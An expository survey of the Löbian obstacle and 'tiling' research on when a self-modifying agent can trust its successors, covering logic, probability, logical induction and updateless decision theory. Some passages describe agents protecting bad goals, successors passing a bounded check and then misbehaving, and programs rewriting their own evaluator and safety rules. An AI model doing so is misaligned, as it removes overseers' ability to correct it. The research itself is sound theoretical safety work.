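Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless series of agents whose reasoning never falls below a fixed level. One uses an infinite list of theories, U0, U1, U2 and so on. Each contains PA and has axioms stating that whatever the next theory proves is true, but none has axioms that directly state this about itself.

The simplest form of this fails because the theories are identical except for their numbers. U0 can prove that any proof in U0 becomes a proof in U1 when every theory number in it is raised by one. Since U0 has an axiom that U1's proofs are correct, it can then prove that its own proofs are correct, which makes it inconsistent.

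Yudkowsky and Herreshoff block this argument by attaching a condition to the axiom. For each n, the axiom of U*n* becomes:

If n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then whatever the next theory proves is true.

An agent can check this condition for any particular n by looking at one number, so it can approve its successor, which can approve the next, without end. But U0 cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would prove that set theory is consistent, which U0 cannot do. U0 therefore cannot show that the numbers in a proof can always go up by one.

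Assuming in U0 that the condition holds for every n brings back the original contradiction, so U0 proves that the condition fails for some n. Such a failure would mean that set theory contains a contradiction, and almost all mathematicians believe that it does not. If they are right, U0 is consistent but not sound, because it proves a false statement.

Such an agent could make serious mistakes. Suppose its goal is for someone to press a button eventually. It might plan to search for a contradiction in set theory and press the button when it finds one. U0 proves that the search will succeed, so the plan satisfies the agent's rule, but the agent will search forever.

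The other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same theory, which contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. Its new axiom is that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then that statement is true of κ − 1.

In the tank example, each agent would act only if it could prove that the tank was safe for the next κ steps. Suppose that the successor takes over after one step:

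1. The successor acts only if it proves that the tank will be safe for κ steps from then on.
2. By the axiom, the original agent can conclude that the tank will be safe for κ − 1 of those steps.
3. The original agent checks the first step itself, which makes κ steps in all.

The original agent has now met the standard that the successor will use. The number does not decrease, because the successor can repeat the argument with the same κ.

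The theory is also consistent. If κ is 0, the new axiom has no effect. If everything the theory proves is true when κ is some number n, then the axiom holds when κ is n + 1, because κ − 1 is then n. So the theory's axioms hold whatever number κ stands for. An outside observer can conclude that the tank will be safe for any number of steps, and therefore forever. The agent cannot, and it is unclear what κ should mean to the agent or why it should care about κ steps in particular. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented both constructions as technical demonstrations, not as realistic ways for an agent to think.

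Benja Fallenstein then found an infinite series of sound theories. Each proves that the next is reliable, but only for statements that some checkable condition holds at every moment, such as "the tank never overflows." This excludes statements such as "someone will eventually press the button." Fallenstein and Soares showed that an agent could also use the series to compare expected rewards if later rewards count for less and the quantities are computable. This covers much of what an agent would want to prove about a successor, but they still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

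Abram Demski reported in *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* (2015) that two further constructions avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Researchers considered neither the final answer, though Demski thought they had not explained clearly enough what was missing. One concern was whether an agent could trust reasoning like its own when it found that reasoning elsewhere in the world.

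### Weaver's notion of assertibility

The mathematician Nik Weaver had already worked on this concern. His *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) begins with a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own theory T. The machine may take a certain action if it establishes a statement A. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine can conclude that T proves A, but without the reflection principle it cannot conclude that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can already infer that the check will succeed.

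The designers can easily fix this case by letting the machine act when it proves either A or "T proves A". But the fix doesn't cover a machine that can prove "either A is true or T proves A" without being able to prove either half. Nor does it cover a machine that needs to establish that A(n) is true for every number n, but can prove only that T proves A(n) for every n.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some theory T could always infer "A(n) is true for every n" from "T proves A(n) for every n". Weaver shows that no consistent theory containing PA can. Let A(n) be the statement that n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in T. T can prove, by considering two cases, that A(n) is provable in T for every n. If n is not the code number of such a proof, a simple check proves A(n). If it is, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If T could then infer that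 A(n) is true for every n, it would prove its own consistency.

The designers cannot tell the machine to ignore the words "T proves" either. PA proves "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves that 0 = 1". Removing the words "PA proves" from the quoted sentence leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver's solution adds the notion of assertibility. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The theory contains the axiom "if A, then A is assertible" for every statement A, but not the reverse, "if A is assertible, then A". It also does not assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

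These omissions prevent a paradox, as the sentence "This sentence is not assertible" shows. If it holds, it is not assertible, but the axiom implies that it is, so the theory refutes it. Deriving a contradiction from there would require either the reverse axiom or the assumption that the sentence is assertible or not assertible.

The enlarged theory can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, including those about assertibility. Weaver then adds a rule that if A permits an action, "A is assertible" also permits it. This rule lets the machine act on its assistant's report, and it also works in the harder cases.

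The machine still cannot prove that everything assertible is true. It acts on assertible statements because its designers built it to, which is safe only if the original theory is sound. If the designers started from PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the enlarged theory would prove that "0 = 1" is assertible. It would follow that every statement is assertible, so the machine could take any action that some statement permits.

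### Successors that think but do not act

A successor that acts for itself is harder to deal with, because the original agent has to approve all its decisions in advance. Weaver suggests that one way to avoid this is to have the successor only look for theorems and let the original agent decide what to do about them. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

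Under this arrangement, the machine could still make unlimited improvements to the part that searches for proofs, which does the difficult work. But the part that decides when to act never improves, and every action has to pass through it. That could be a serious disadvantage for a machine that has to react quickly or that sends independent copies of itself far away.

Recent work on programming languages uses a similar division. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a program that can change the rules by which it runs other programs. Each change needs a proof that everything that worked before will still give the same result, and the proof checker Lean verifies that proof. In a demonstration, the system allowed a change that made a number followed by other numbers mean multiplication, so that "(2 3 4)" gave 24. It refused a change that would have doubled every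 numerical answer.

The standards for accepting changes can also change, but only if the new standards pass another gate one level up. A language model can propose both the changes and their proofs, so the part that has to be trusted can stay small. The system does not need to prove that Lean is reliable, because its designers accepted Lean from the start. Amin leaves open the theory of repeated self-modification of this kind.

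Weaver also gives a construction for successors that do act. It uses an endless series of numbers, κ1, κ2, κ3, ..., each exactly 1 larger than the next. The first agent acts only if it can prove that acting makes it assertible that the goal will be achieved, with "it is assertible that" repeated κ1 times. Its successor must prove the same with κ2 repetitions. The first agent can show that whatever its successor proves is assertible. This adds one repetition to the successor's κ2, giving κ1, so the first agent can approve the successor.

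Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease by 1 forever, but the theory is consistent because any proof uses only finitely many of these numbers, and a large enough κ1 satisfies the conditions on those. Weaver accepts that this is a nonstandard solution and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard one. Like parametric polymorphism, the solution keeps the chain going by leaving the starting number unspecified, and it is just as hard to say what an agent would mean by κ1 repetitions.

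### Logics of belief that avoid Löb's theorem

Another approach gives up one of the conditions that Löb's theorem needs. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applies this to the logics that philosophers and computer scientists use to describe knowledge and belief. In such a logic, the theorem holds for an agent's beliefs if the agent meets four conditions:

- It can consider self-referring sentences, such as "If I believe this sentence, then 1 + 1 = 3".
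- It believes whatever follows from its beliefs by a simple step of logic.
- It believes every theorem of the logic.
- If it believes something, it believes that it believes it.

The last condition, called positive introspection, is part of standard logics of belief, which also assume that an agent never believes a contradiction. Adding self-referring sentences to such a logic makes the agent believe one. If the agent never believes a contradiction, then the statement "if I believe a contradiction, the contradiction is true" holds trivially. The agent believes this statement because it is a theorem, so by Löb's theorem it also believes the contradiction.

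Ahrenbach avoids this by dropping positive introspection, so an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. Ahrenbach considers this realistic for people and for machines with limited information about the world. In one of the two resulting logics, an agent that believes a claim cannot also believe that it doesn't know the claim. The other logic requires only that the agent cannot know that it doesn't know the claim.

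The half of each logic that deals with knowledge has another problem. In both logics, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows every theorem. Consider the sentence "I do not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know it. But that is what the sentence states, so the sentence is a theorem and the agent must know it, which is a contradiction. This is a version of the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960, and it does not use positive introspection. Both logics are therefore inconsistent if they allow such sentences about knowledge, although the argument does not apply to the parts that deal only with belief.

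These logics also would not help an agent that relies on formal proof. If T proves a statement, T also proves that the statement is provable in T, so the agent has positive introspection whether or not its designers want it.

### Whether real agents need proofs

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thinks the whole problem is avoidable. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he argues that AI made its recent progress by moving from logic to statistical learning, and that an agent which insists on proof will be too inefficient to behave intelligently. Proof would not give it certainty anyway, because any conclusion about the outside world depends on assumptions about how likely different observations are and on the agent's memory being reliable. In the tank example, a flawless proof would not protect against a broken water gauge.

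Hibbard also argues that Gödel's and Löb's theorems do not apply to agents in a finite universe. By one physical estimate, the universe can hold no more than about 10^124 bits of information over the next trillion years, so an agent only has to reason about a finite number of things. A statement about all of them is equivalent to a very long list of particular statements, each of which a program could in principle check. The theory of such a finite world is consistent and complete. It cannot express its own consistency, because it has too few numbers to give every possible proof a code number.

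That blocks the usual proof of Gödel's second theorem, but it does not give the agent a reason to trust its successor. Hibbard accepts that the list would be far too long to check, so the agent would still have to search for ordinary proofs. If it cannot make a general statement about all proofs, it also cannot state that all its successor's proofs will be correct. It could make this claim about proofs short enough to fit in the successor's memory, but it would need a practical way to prove it.

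The point about efficiency is harder to answer. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced *Vingean Reflection*, accepts that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but justifies studying them on the grounds that proof is the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. Expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, does not respect the Vingean principle.

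On this view, the obstacle tests how well people understand reliable self-reference. If nobody can explain how an idealised agent could have good reason to trust a copy of itself, nobody fully understands what would justify such trust in a more complicated system. This is a good reason to study the problem, but it is not evidence that a system that learns from experience will encounter it.

Fallenstein and Soares give two reasons to expect the problem to matter outside their model. First, formal logic suits reasoning about computer code, even if it may be a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, and a self-improving system might well use it when it needs high confidence that its successor has some property. Second, the difficulties may also arise without formal proof. Paul Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid the obstacle by using probabilities instead, but their system had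 the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

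## Self-trust by probability, bounded proof and expected utility

An agent meets the Löbian obstacle when it demands a proof that every proof its successor might find is right. It could weaken this demand by limiting the length of the proofs, accepting a high probability instead of certainty, or requiring only that rewriting its successor would not look like an improvement.

### Trusting proofs up to a fixed length

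Moser and colleagues made a correct search possible by limiting how long programs run, and limits help with proofs too. Suppose the successor that controls the water tank accepts only proofs of at most n symbols. For any particular n and any statement A, T proves

if T proves A in at most n symbols, then A.

For any fixed n, T can prove the statement "if A has a proof in T of at most n symbols, then A." There are only finitely many strings of that length or shorter, so a program can check them all. If one of them is a proof of A, then T proves A, and the statement follows. If none is, T can reproduce the search and prove that no such proof exists, which makes the "if" part false and the statement true. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns proofs of any length.

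Searching every string is infeasible, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of 100 symbols. The logician Pavel Pudlák found a much shorter method in *On the Length of Proofs of Finitistic Consistency Statements in First Order Theories* (1986). T cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to a given complexity, and the length of a proof limits the complexity of the sentences in it. T can therefore show that the axioms used in a proof of n symbols are true and that each step preserves truth.

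Pudlák bounded the proof length when A is a contradiction, so that the statement to prove is "T has no proof of a contradiction in n symbols or fewer". For a wide range of theories, the length of the shortest proof grows no faster than some fixed power of n, but at least as fast as some smaller power. The following year he tightened both bounds until they were close together and nearly proportional to n.

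So trusting longer proofs takes a longer justification. An agent that can handle proofs of a million symbols might need more than a million to justify a successor with the same limit. Pudlák's bounds are too loose to settle whether it would. But if the justification had to be twice as long as the proofs it covers, each generation would have to halve its limit, and a line of agents that started with a trillion symbols would be down to about a million after 20 generations. The chain of weaker theories could last longer than the stars, so this decline would be much faster.

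### Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem

An agent that wants an endless line of successors would prefer a single proof that covers every n. For a fixed statement A, no such proof exists unless T proves A. Such a proof would show that, for every n, if T proves A in at most n symbols, then A holds. This is the reflection principle for A, so Löb's theorem applies as before.

Andrew Critch, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), dealt with a case that the original theorem does not cover, in which both the statement and the length limit change over time. Let A(k) be a statement about step k, such as "opening all the inlets at step k is safe", and let f(k) be the longest proof that the successor may use at that step. Suppose that T proves, for every k above some point,

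if T proves A(k) in at most f(k) symbols, then A(k).

Critch showed that if f grows fast enough, T also proves A(k) itself for every k above some point. In an efficient proof system, f only has to grow faster than a certain power of the number of digits in k.

The number of digits matters because writing a particular k into a general proof turns it into a proof about that k. For k = 1,000,000 this takes seven digits, so the general proof would justify trust in million-symbol proofs with almost no added length. Löb's argument would then fit easily within the limit. When T proves the principle separately for each length, the proofs grow with the length and the argument no longer fits.

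In the water tank example, a single proof of this kind would lead T to prove that opening all the inlets is safe at every late enough step, which a sound theory cannot do. The agent can establish trust for any one limit it names, but not for all limits at once.

Critch's theorem also shows that two programs can cooperate when each does so if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other will. For every k, if there is a short proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate. By the theorem, they therefore do cooperate once k is large enough, even though it might seem that both could wait forever for the other to go first.

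### Armstrong's observation about probability

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in *Probabilistic Löb Theorem* (2013) that the obstacle does not apply to reasoners who work with probabilities. He replaced "T proves A" with "the reasoner gives A a probability of at least 90%", or any other threshold below 100%, and found that Löb's argument fails.

A reasoner that is 90% sure of A and 90% sure of "if A then B" may be only 80% sure of B, because the doubts add up. Confidence can therefore fall at each step in a chain of reasoning.

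A more basic difference is that a probabilistic reasoner can be quite certain that it is uncertain, whereas a consistent T can never prove that it fails to prove something, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. Suppose the reasoner knows that it gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. It can then accept "if I give heads at least 90%, the coin will land heads", since the "if" part is false, and still have no reason to expect heads. Löb's theorem rules out the corresponding move for T, which can prove "if I prove S, then S" only when it also proves S.

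Demski, Hsia and Rapoport note in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that Armstrong removed an objection but did not show that any particular agent would approve its successor.

### A reasoner that knows its own probabilities, almost

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues tried to build a suitable reasoner in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They wanted a probability function P that could apply to statements about P itself. Their reflection scheme is that for every sentence A and all fractions a and b,

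if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

If the reasoner gives A a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7. Christiano and colleagues proved that some P satisfies the whole scheme and obeys the ordinary laws of probability.

Without that small gap, the scheme would be contradictory because of sentences like G, "P gives this sentence a probability below 1". If P(G) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of that, and therefore certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. So P(G) must be 1, and the reasoner is certain of a false sentence. By the scheme, it is also certain that P(G) is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on. It therefore wrongly believes that P(G) falls short of 1, but only by an infinitesimal amount, smaller than any ordinary fraction.

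The procrastination paradox arose in this system even though its mistake is only infinitesimal. The system has two other drawbacks as a basis for self-trust. The proof shows that a suitable P exists but gives no program that computes it, and the scheme only describes a reasoner that knows what its probabilities are, without necessarily having grounds to think they are good.

### Logical induction

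*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, gives a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. The method works like a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price on a given day is the probability that the method assigns to the sentence that day.

Probability theorists often defend the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that are sure to lose money overall. As Demski and colleagues explain, this argument assumes a bookmaker who can see every logical consequence of a person's beliefs, which is unfair to someone who has not had time to work them out. A logical inductor meets a weaker standard, which requires that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

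Garrabrant and colleagues derived many properties from this one condition, and the closest to a solution of the Löbian obstacle is self-trust. Suppose the inductor assumes that on some particular later day it will give a sentence A a probability above p. Under that assumption, its probability for A today is at least about p, with an error that shrinks to zero over time. In the water-tank example, the inductor could reason roughly, "If I later conclude that this valve setting is 99% likely to be safe, then it is about 99% likely to be safe." It does not have to know which calculations its later self will do, so this kind of trust satisfies the Vingean principle.

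The theorem needs a slightly blurred threshold, so that the condition takes effect gradually as the later probability passes p. With a sharp threshold, the theorem would fail for the sentence "the inductor's later probability for this sentence is below 1/2", which is false whenever that probability is above 1/2.

Logical inductors also come to believe that T is consistent up to any computable bound. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability that T has no contradiction of f(n) symbols or fewer approaches 1 as the day number n increases. The inductor is not held back by Pudlák's lower bound on proof length, because it doesn't wait for a proof. Traders who keep betting that a contradiction will soon appear keep losing money. If T is sound, it neither proves nor refutes the claim that it has no contradiction of any length, so the inductor's probability for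 that claim settles strictly between 0 and 1, as it does for every claim T leaves open.

These results hold in the limit, and the theorems don't establish how long an inductor takes to approach it. Demski and colleagues note that an inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything". A machine that had to decide now whether to trust its successor could not use these theorems to determine whether its current probabilities were reliable.

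The algorithm is also far too slow to run on a problem of practical size. Each day it considers a longer list of traders and tries combinations of prices one after another, looking for one at which the traders cannot profit. With 100 sentences priced to the nearest cent, there are more than 10^200 combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues offered the algorithm as a theoretical model of good reasoning under limited computation.

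Self-trust also covers only an inductor's own future. A successor with a different design would have different prices. *What Comes With Cheap Math* describes a project with Anson Berns on when one logical inductor should defer to another. It uses inductors to model both human scientific and philosophical progress and how AI improves over time, to ask when people could be justified in trusting the AI. Claude did most of the mathematics and verified it with the proof checker Lean. Lean guarantees that the formal statements follow from their assumptions, but several times the formal statement was much weaker than the claim in English. The model also leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies, where announcing a prediction helps to make it true. So far the project has produced promising leads more than an account of justified trust.

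### Trust as having no wish to interfere

Demski and colleagues define trust differently. One agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify it, the first agent would not prefer to. The two may be the same agent at different times. Under this definition, an agent only has to compare expected utilities and never has to prove anything about its successor.

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser can fail this test. Suppose that a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that takes the result into account refuses. An agent that foresaw this before the toss would want to rewrite itself to pay.

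Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. The agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it saw anything, so it pays the $10. Demski and colleagues knew of no published tiling theorem for UDT and set out to supply one.

UDT has two versions. UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy at the start, with a response to every possible observation. UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, when the observation comes.

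The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes only **Policy Fairness**, meaning that how well an agent does depends only on how it behaves. An environment may penalize agents for walking east, since any agent can walk another way, but not for being written in C++ or running on one kind of chip. The theorem needs some assumption like this because an environment could otherwise penalize agents for not modifying their own code.

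Under Policy Fairness, any policy that includes rewriting the agent's own code has the same value as a policy that produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

This is correct but rather trivial, because the agent has already settled every future response in a single calculation and has no later self whose decisions it must trust. It also violates the Vingean principle.

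### Policy Coordination

UDT 1.0 is more realistic because it makes each decision only when it comes up, but its separate decisions can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice. It forgets its first choice before making the second, though it knows which try it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it does better by pressing red. It may therefore press red both times and get only $5. Such an agent would want to rewrite itself so that the other choice had to be green.

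The second theorem keeps Policy Fairness and adds Policy Coordination, an assumption that rules out this kind of trap. It requires that if some complete policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each single action from that policy also looks at least as good as the action the agent would take. The button game violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, yet green looks worse on each separate occasion.

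Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. If it did, Policy Fairness would make its policy worth just as much without the self-modification, and Policy Coordination would then make the unmodified action look at least as good.

Demski and colleagues are unhappy with this proof because the agent trusts itself only through "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. That assumption is very nearly the conclusion, and the proof uses nothing about how the agent makes decisions.

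### Faith in Joint Argmax

The third theorem takes Policy Coordination apart and replaces it with assumptions about how the agent reasons. There are five:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: each self-modifying action changes exactly one other response, and it cannot install a further self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: a self-modifying action is worth as much as pretending to do it, if the agent would give the forced response anyway.
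- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: the agent expects "whatever my calculation picks out as best" to do at least as well as the best option it can name.
- *Action Coordination*: the response that looks best by itself is also part of the best combination of responses.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will take whichever action maximises its expected utility, though it need not know which one that is.

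Suppose a robot could solder one of its circuits today so that it must answer a certain request in a fixed way tomorrow. The proof that it has no reason to do so runs like this:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, soldering is worth as much as pretending to solder, given that tomorrow's answer will be the one the circuit would have forced.
2. That cannot be worth more than the best combination of an action today and an answer tomorrow.
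3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the robot expects to do at least as well if tomorrow's answer is whatever its search for the best combination selects.
4. By Action Coordination, the same answer will look best by itself tomorrow.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the robot will give that answer anyway. So some action today that leaves the circuit alone is at least as good as soldering.

This improves on the other two proofs because the robot reasons about its decision procedure without first working out tomorrow's answer. An appendix proves a variant with simpler versions of two assumptions, in which learning one response never changes which other response is best.

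Faith in Joint Argmax is still a demanding assumption. Suppose the robot would expect 60, 70 and 80 points from three answers if it thought about each one. Before doing that thinking, it must already expect at least 80 from "whichever answer I pick". Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They say it almost violates the Vingean principle, because the agent can be ignorant of its future actions but must know how good they are.

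Action Coordination is also a substantial assumption. The button game violates it, because red looks best on each occasion but green belongs to the best pair. So this theorem, like the previous one, assumes that the actions that look best to the agent one at a time are also best together.

The conclusion is also only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. It may be indifferent, in which case it could still do so. The agent also judges by its own beliefs and utility function, so, like a Gödel machine, it would protect a bad goal.

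Demski and colleagues expect that Limited Self-Modification can be relaxed but not dropped. An agent that learns from experience can find out how good a change is only by seeing its results. If a change alters all the agent's later behaviour, or starts an endless chain of further changes, the agent never sees all the results.

### Attempts to weaken the assumptions

The next step is to give the agent realistic beliefs, and Demski and colleagues would like to use logical induction for this. Logical induction fits badly with UDT because an updateless agent acts on what it would have committed to at the start, when a logical inductor's beliefs are arbitrary.

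Size is also a problem. For a policy to cover everything the agent might come to believe, the agent needs probabilities for its possible states of belief. But a sentence that lists all its current probabilities is longer than any sentence it has yet assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that handles these oversized sentences. Demski and colleagues only conjecture that this and some further conditions will lead to a better theorem.

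*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the chess-move assumption. It first allows the agent to be wrong by some amount ε about how good its own choice will be. This error does not grow in the proof, so no self-modification can look more than ε better than making no change. The paper then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns from the rewards, and proves that its average error shrinks to zero.

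An agent's average error can go to zero even if it never stops making serious errors. If it made one on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the errors would affect 1% of the first 10,000 rounds and 0.1% of the first million. One of these errors might be enough to make the agent rewrite something it could not restore.

Action Coordination needs separate assumptions, and the paper offers several options. One is to assume that the agent's response in one situation carries no information about its response in another, and that some action in the first is best whatever happens in the second. Another drops the independence assumption and requires only that the action the agent actually takes be best in this way, which the agent can check against its own estimates. The agent may then choose a policy that is not the best available.

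The last option needs no such structure, but it requires the agent to try every combination of actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. The agent can merely pretend to carry out self-modifications, since Fine-Grained Fairness lets it learn their value that way, but it must actually try everything else. For example, the agent that controls the water tank must sometimes open all the inlets.

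Limited Self-Modification remains throughout, and the proof assumes that a single inductor sets all the probabilities. The paper lists as an open question what happens if the successor runs its own inductor. That case matters most for recursive self-improvement, because a successor worth building will presumably have better beliefs than its maker.

According to *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, relaxes another part of the original setup. It no longer treats self-modifications as a special class of action that always works as intended. Instead, any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning, as ordinary accidents do. Demski calls this an incremental improvement.

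### Approximate trust over a bounded horizon

Zhang and colleagues claim that a self-improving system can do without most of this. Their starting point is an observation by John von Neumann in the 1940s that simple machines can only build machines simpler than themselves, while above some critical level of complexity a machine can build others as complex as itself or more so. They propose that the ability to simulate itself marks a similar "introspection threshold" for a self-improving system. The system needs no proof that its successor is reliable, they argue, only approximate trust over the same limited number of steps, T, that it uses to simulate itself. (This T is a number, not a theory.)

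For one successor and one fixed T, the claim is sound, because running a program for a million steps and observing the result raises no problem with Löb's theorem. But Zhang and colleagues do not define approximate trust or say how large an error it allows, and over many generations that size is crucial. If each agent is 99% likely to be right about its successor, and the errors are independent, a line of 100 agents has about a 37% chance of containing no mistake.

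A simulation also covers fewer of a more capable successor's decisions. If the successor takes a thousand times as many steps per decision, the same T covers a thousandth as many decisions. The agent could raise T to compensate, but only by giving up the Vingean principle. A successor that behaves well for T steps and opens all the inlets on the next step would pass the check.

A good first update also isn't strong evidence about later ones. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves this with two systems that no test of the first update could tell apart. Both start by solving one task out of four, and the same validated change raises both to two. One system can then find a further change that solves a third task, while the other stays at two permanently.

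Zhang and colleagues prove that every change their system makes is globally optimal, but only for a version that accepts changes the way a Gödel machine does, and that version is again subject to the Löbian obstacle. The version that relies on approximate trust has no such guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a program of their kind can reach any source code through some series of self-modifications, including code without its safety rules or its evaluator. The proof uses a program that accepts every proposed change, so it does not show that a program with a sensible evaluator would do this. Still, the program can rewrite its evaluator, so an agent cannot rely on its successor to keep the same standards. The researchers conclude that a safety rule is secure only if something outside the program enforces it, such as hardware that the program cannot alter or a person with a veto.

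## How much stronger than its maker a successor can be

The Löbian obstacle limits what a machine can prove about its successor without limiting what the successor can prove. Suppose a machine proves theorems in a theory T and builds a successor that uses T plus one new axiom, "T is consistent". If T is consistent, the successor can prove everything the machine can and at least one more theorem, because by Gödel's second theorem T does not prove its own consistency.

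### A child with one more axiom

The parent needs no insight to write this child. A short routine can turn the text of T's axioms and rules into the arithmetical sentence "no number is the code of a proof in T that 0 = 1". The parent adds that sentence to its axioms and prints the result.

The new axiom lets the child prove, for example, that a program searching for a contradiction in T will never halt. But the gain is modest. If T is PA, the child still cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. It needs the stronger axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true, which the parent could add just as mechanically.

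The parent cannot prove that the child is consistent, because that would also prove T consistent. It cannot even prove "if T is consistent, then so is the child". If it could, the child, which has "T is consistent" as an axiom, would prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do.

A consistent parent can produce an inconsistent child. Suppose the parent reasons in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This theory is consistent. The child adds the axiom that the parent's theory is consistent, which implies that PA is consistent. But the child also inherits the axiom that PA is inconsistent, so it has a contradiction and can prove anything. A parent with a sound theory always produces a sound child, but it cannot prove that its own theory is sound.

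The theorem that makes the child stronger is also the reason its parent cannot certify it. This reverses the trade-off in the chain of weaker theories from T3 down to PA, where each agent could approve its successor but the successor could prove less.

### Shorter proofs

A stronger theory can also prove old theorems much faster. Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a stronger system shortens some proofs by more than any computable function. For any such function f, some theorem has a proof of l symbols in the stronger system but none of f(l) symbols or fewer in the weaker one. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that a single new axiom can have this effect. For the axiom "T is consistent", written here as A, the argument runs as follows:

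1. Suppose some computable f limits the saving. Then every theorem of T that has a proof of l symbols in the child's theory has a proof of at most f(l) symbols in T.
2. For any statement C, the child has a very short proof of "A or C", because A is an axiom.
3. So if T proves "A or C" at all, it does so within a length that a program can calculate from C. The program could check every proof up to that length and find out whether T proves "A or C".
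4. T proves "A or C" exactly when T plus the denial of A proves C. The program could therefore decide what follows from T plus "T is inconsistent".
5. That is impossible. This theory is consistent and contains arithmetic, and no program can decide what such a theory proves.

Pudlák's work on proof length supplies a natural example. PA can prove the statement "PA has no contradiction of a trillion symbols or fewer", but each tenfold increase in the limit makes the shortest proof nearly ten times longer. A successor with the axiom "PA is consistent" can prove the statement almost at once, and a tenfold increase in the limit lengthens its proof by little more than a digit.

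For a machine with limited time, shorter proofs could matter more than the extra theorems. But the known examples of shortened proofs mostly concern consistency or similarly specialised statements. Nobody has shown that the proofs a self-improving system would need, such as proofs that a faster routine is correct, would shrink in the same way.

### Repeating the step

In the same 1939 work that introduced oracles, Turing studied what happens when this step is repeated. T0 is the original theory, T1 adds "T0 is consistent", T2 adds "T1 is consistent", and so on. A theory at level ω, the first infinite ordinal, combines all of these, and level ω + 1 adds that the combined theory is consistent. Turing called such series ordinal logics. Each infinite level needs a label, which is a program that lists the theories to combine.

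Turing proved that every true statement of the form "every whole number passes this check" has a proof at level ω + 1, given the right label. For Goldbach's conjecture, which has this form, the label is built from a program that tests the even numbers from 4 up, one by one. As long as each is the sum of two primes, the program adds the next of the theories T0, T1, T2 and so on to a list. If it finds an exception, it adds a theory U instead. The theory V combines everything on the list, and U is V plus the statement "V is consistent". U and V are defined in terms of each other, which is possible because Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use its own code.

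U then proves Goldbach's conjecture:

1. Suppose the conjecture is false. Then U is on the list, so V contains all of U's axioms, including "V is consistent".
2. V therefore proves its own consistency, so V is inconsistent.
3. But U has the axiom that V is consistent. So the conjecture is true.

We can't rely on this proof unless we already know that the conjecture is true. If it is true, U is the theory at level ω + 1. If it is false, U is inconsistent and proves the conjecture anyway. The hard part is now choosing the label, and Turing thought recognising a good label was the step that needs intuition.

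In 1962, Solomon Feferman went further by adding a stronger axiom at each step, roughly that if T proves a statement for each particular number, the statement holds for every number. He showed that every true statement of arithmetic then has a proof at some level. The labels cause the same problem here, and Feferman and Clifford Spector also found that some ways of choosing one label for every level leave true statements unproved.

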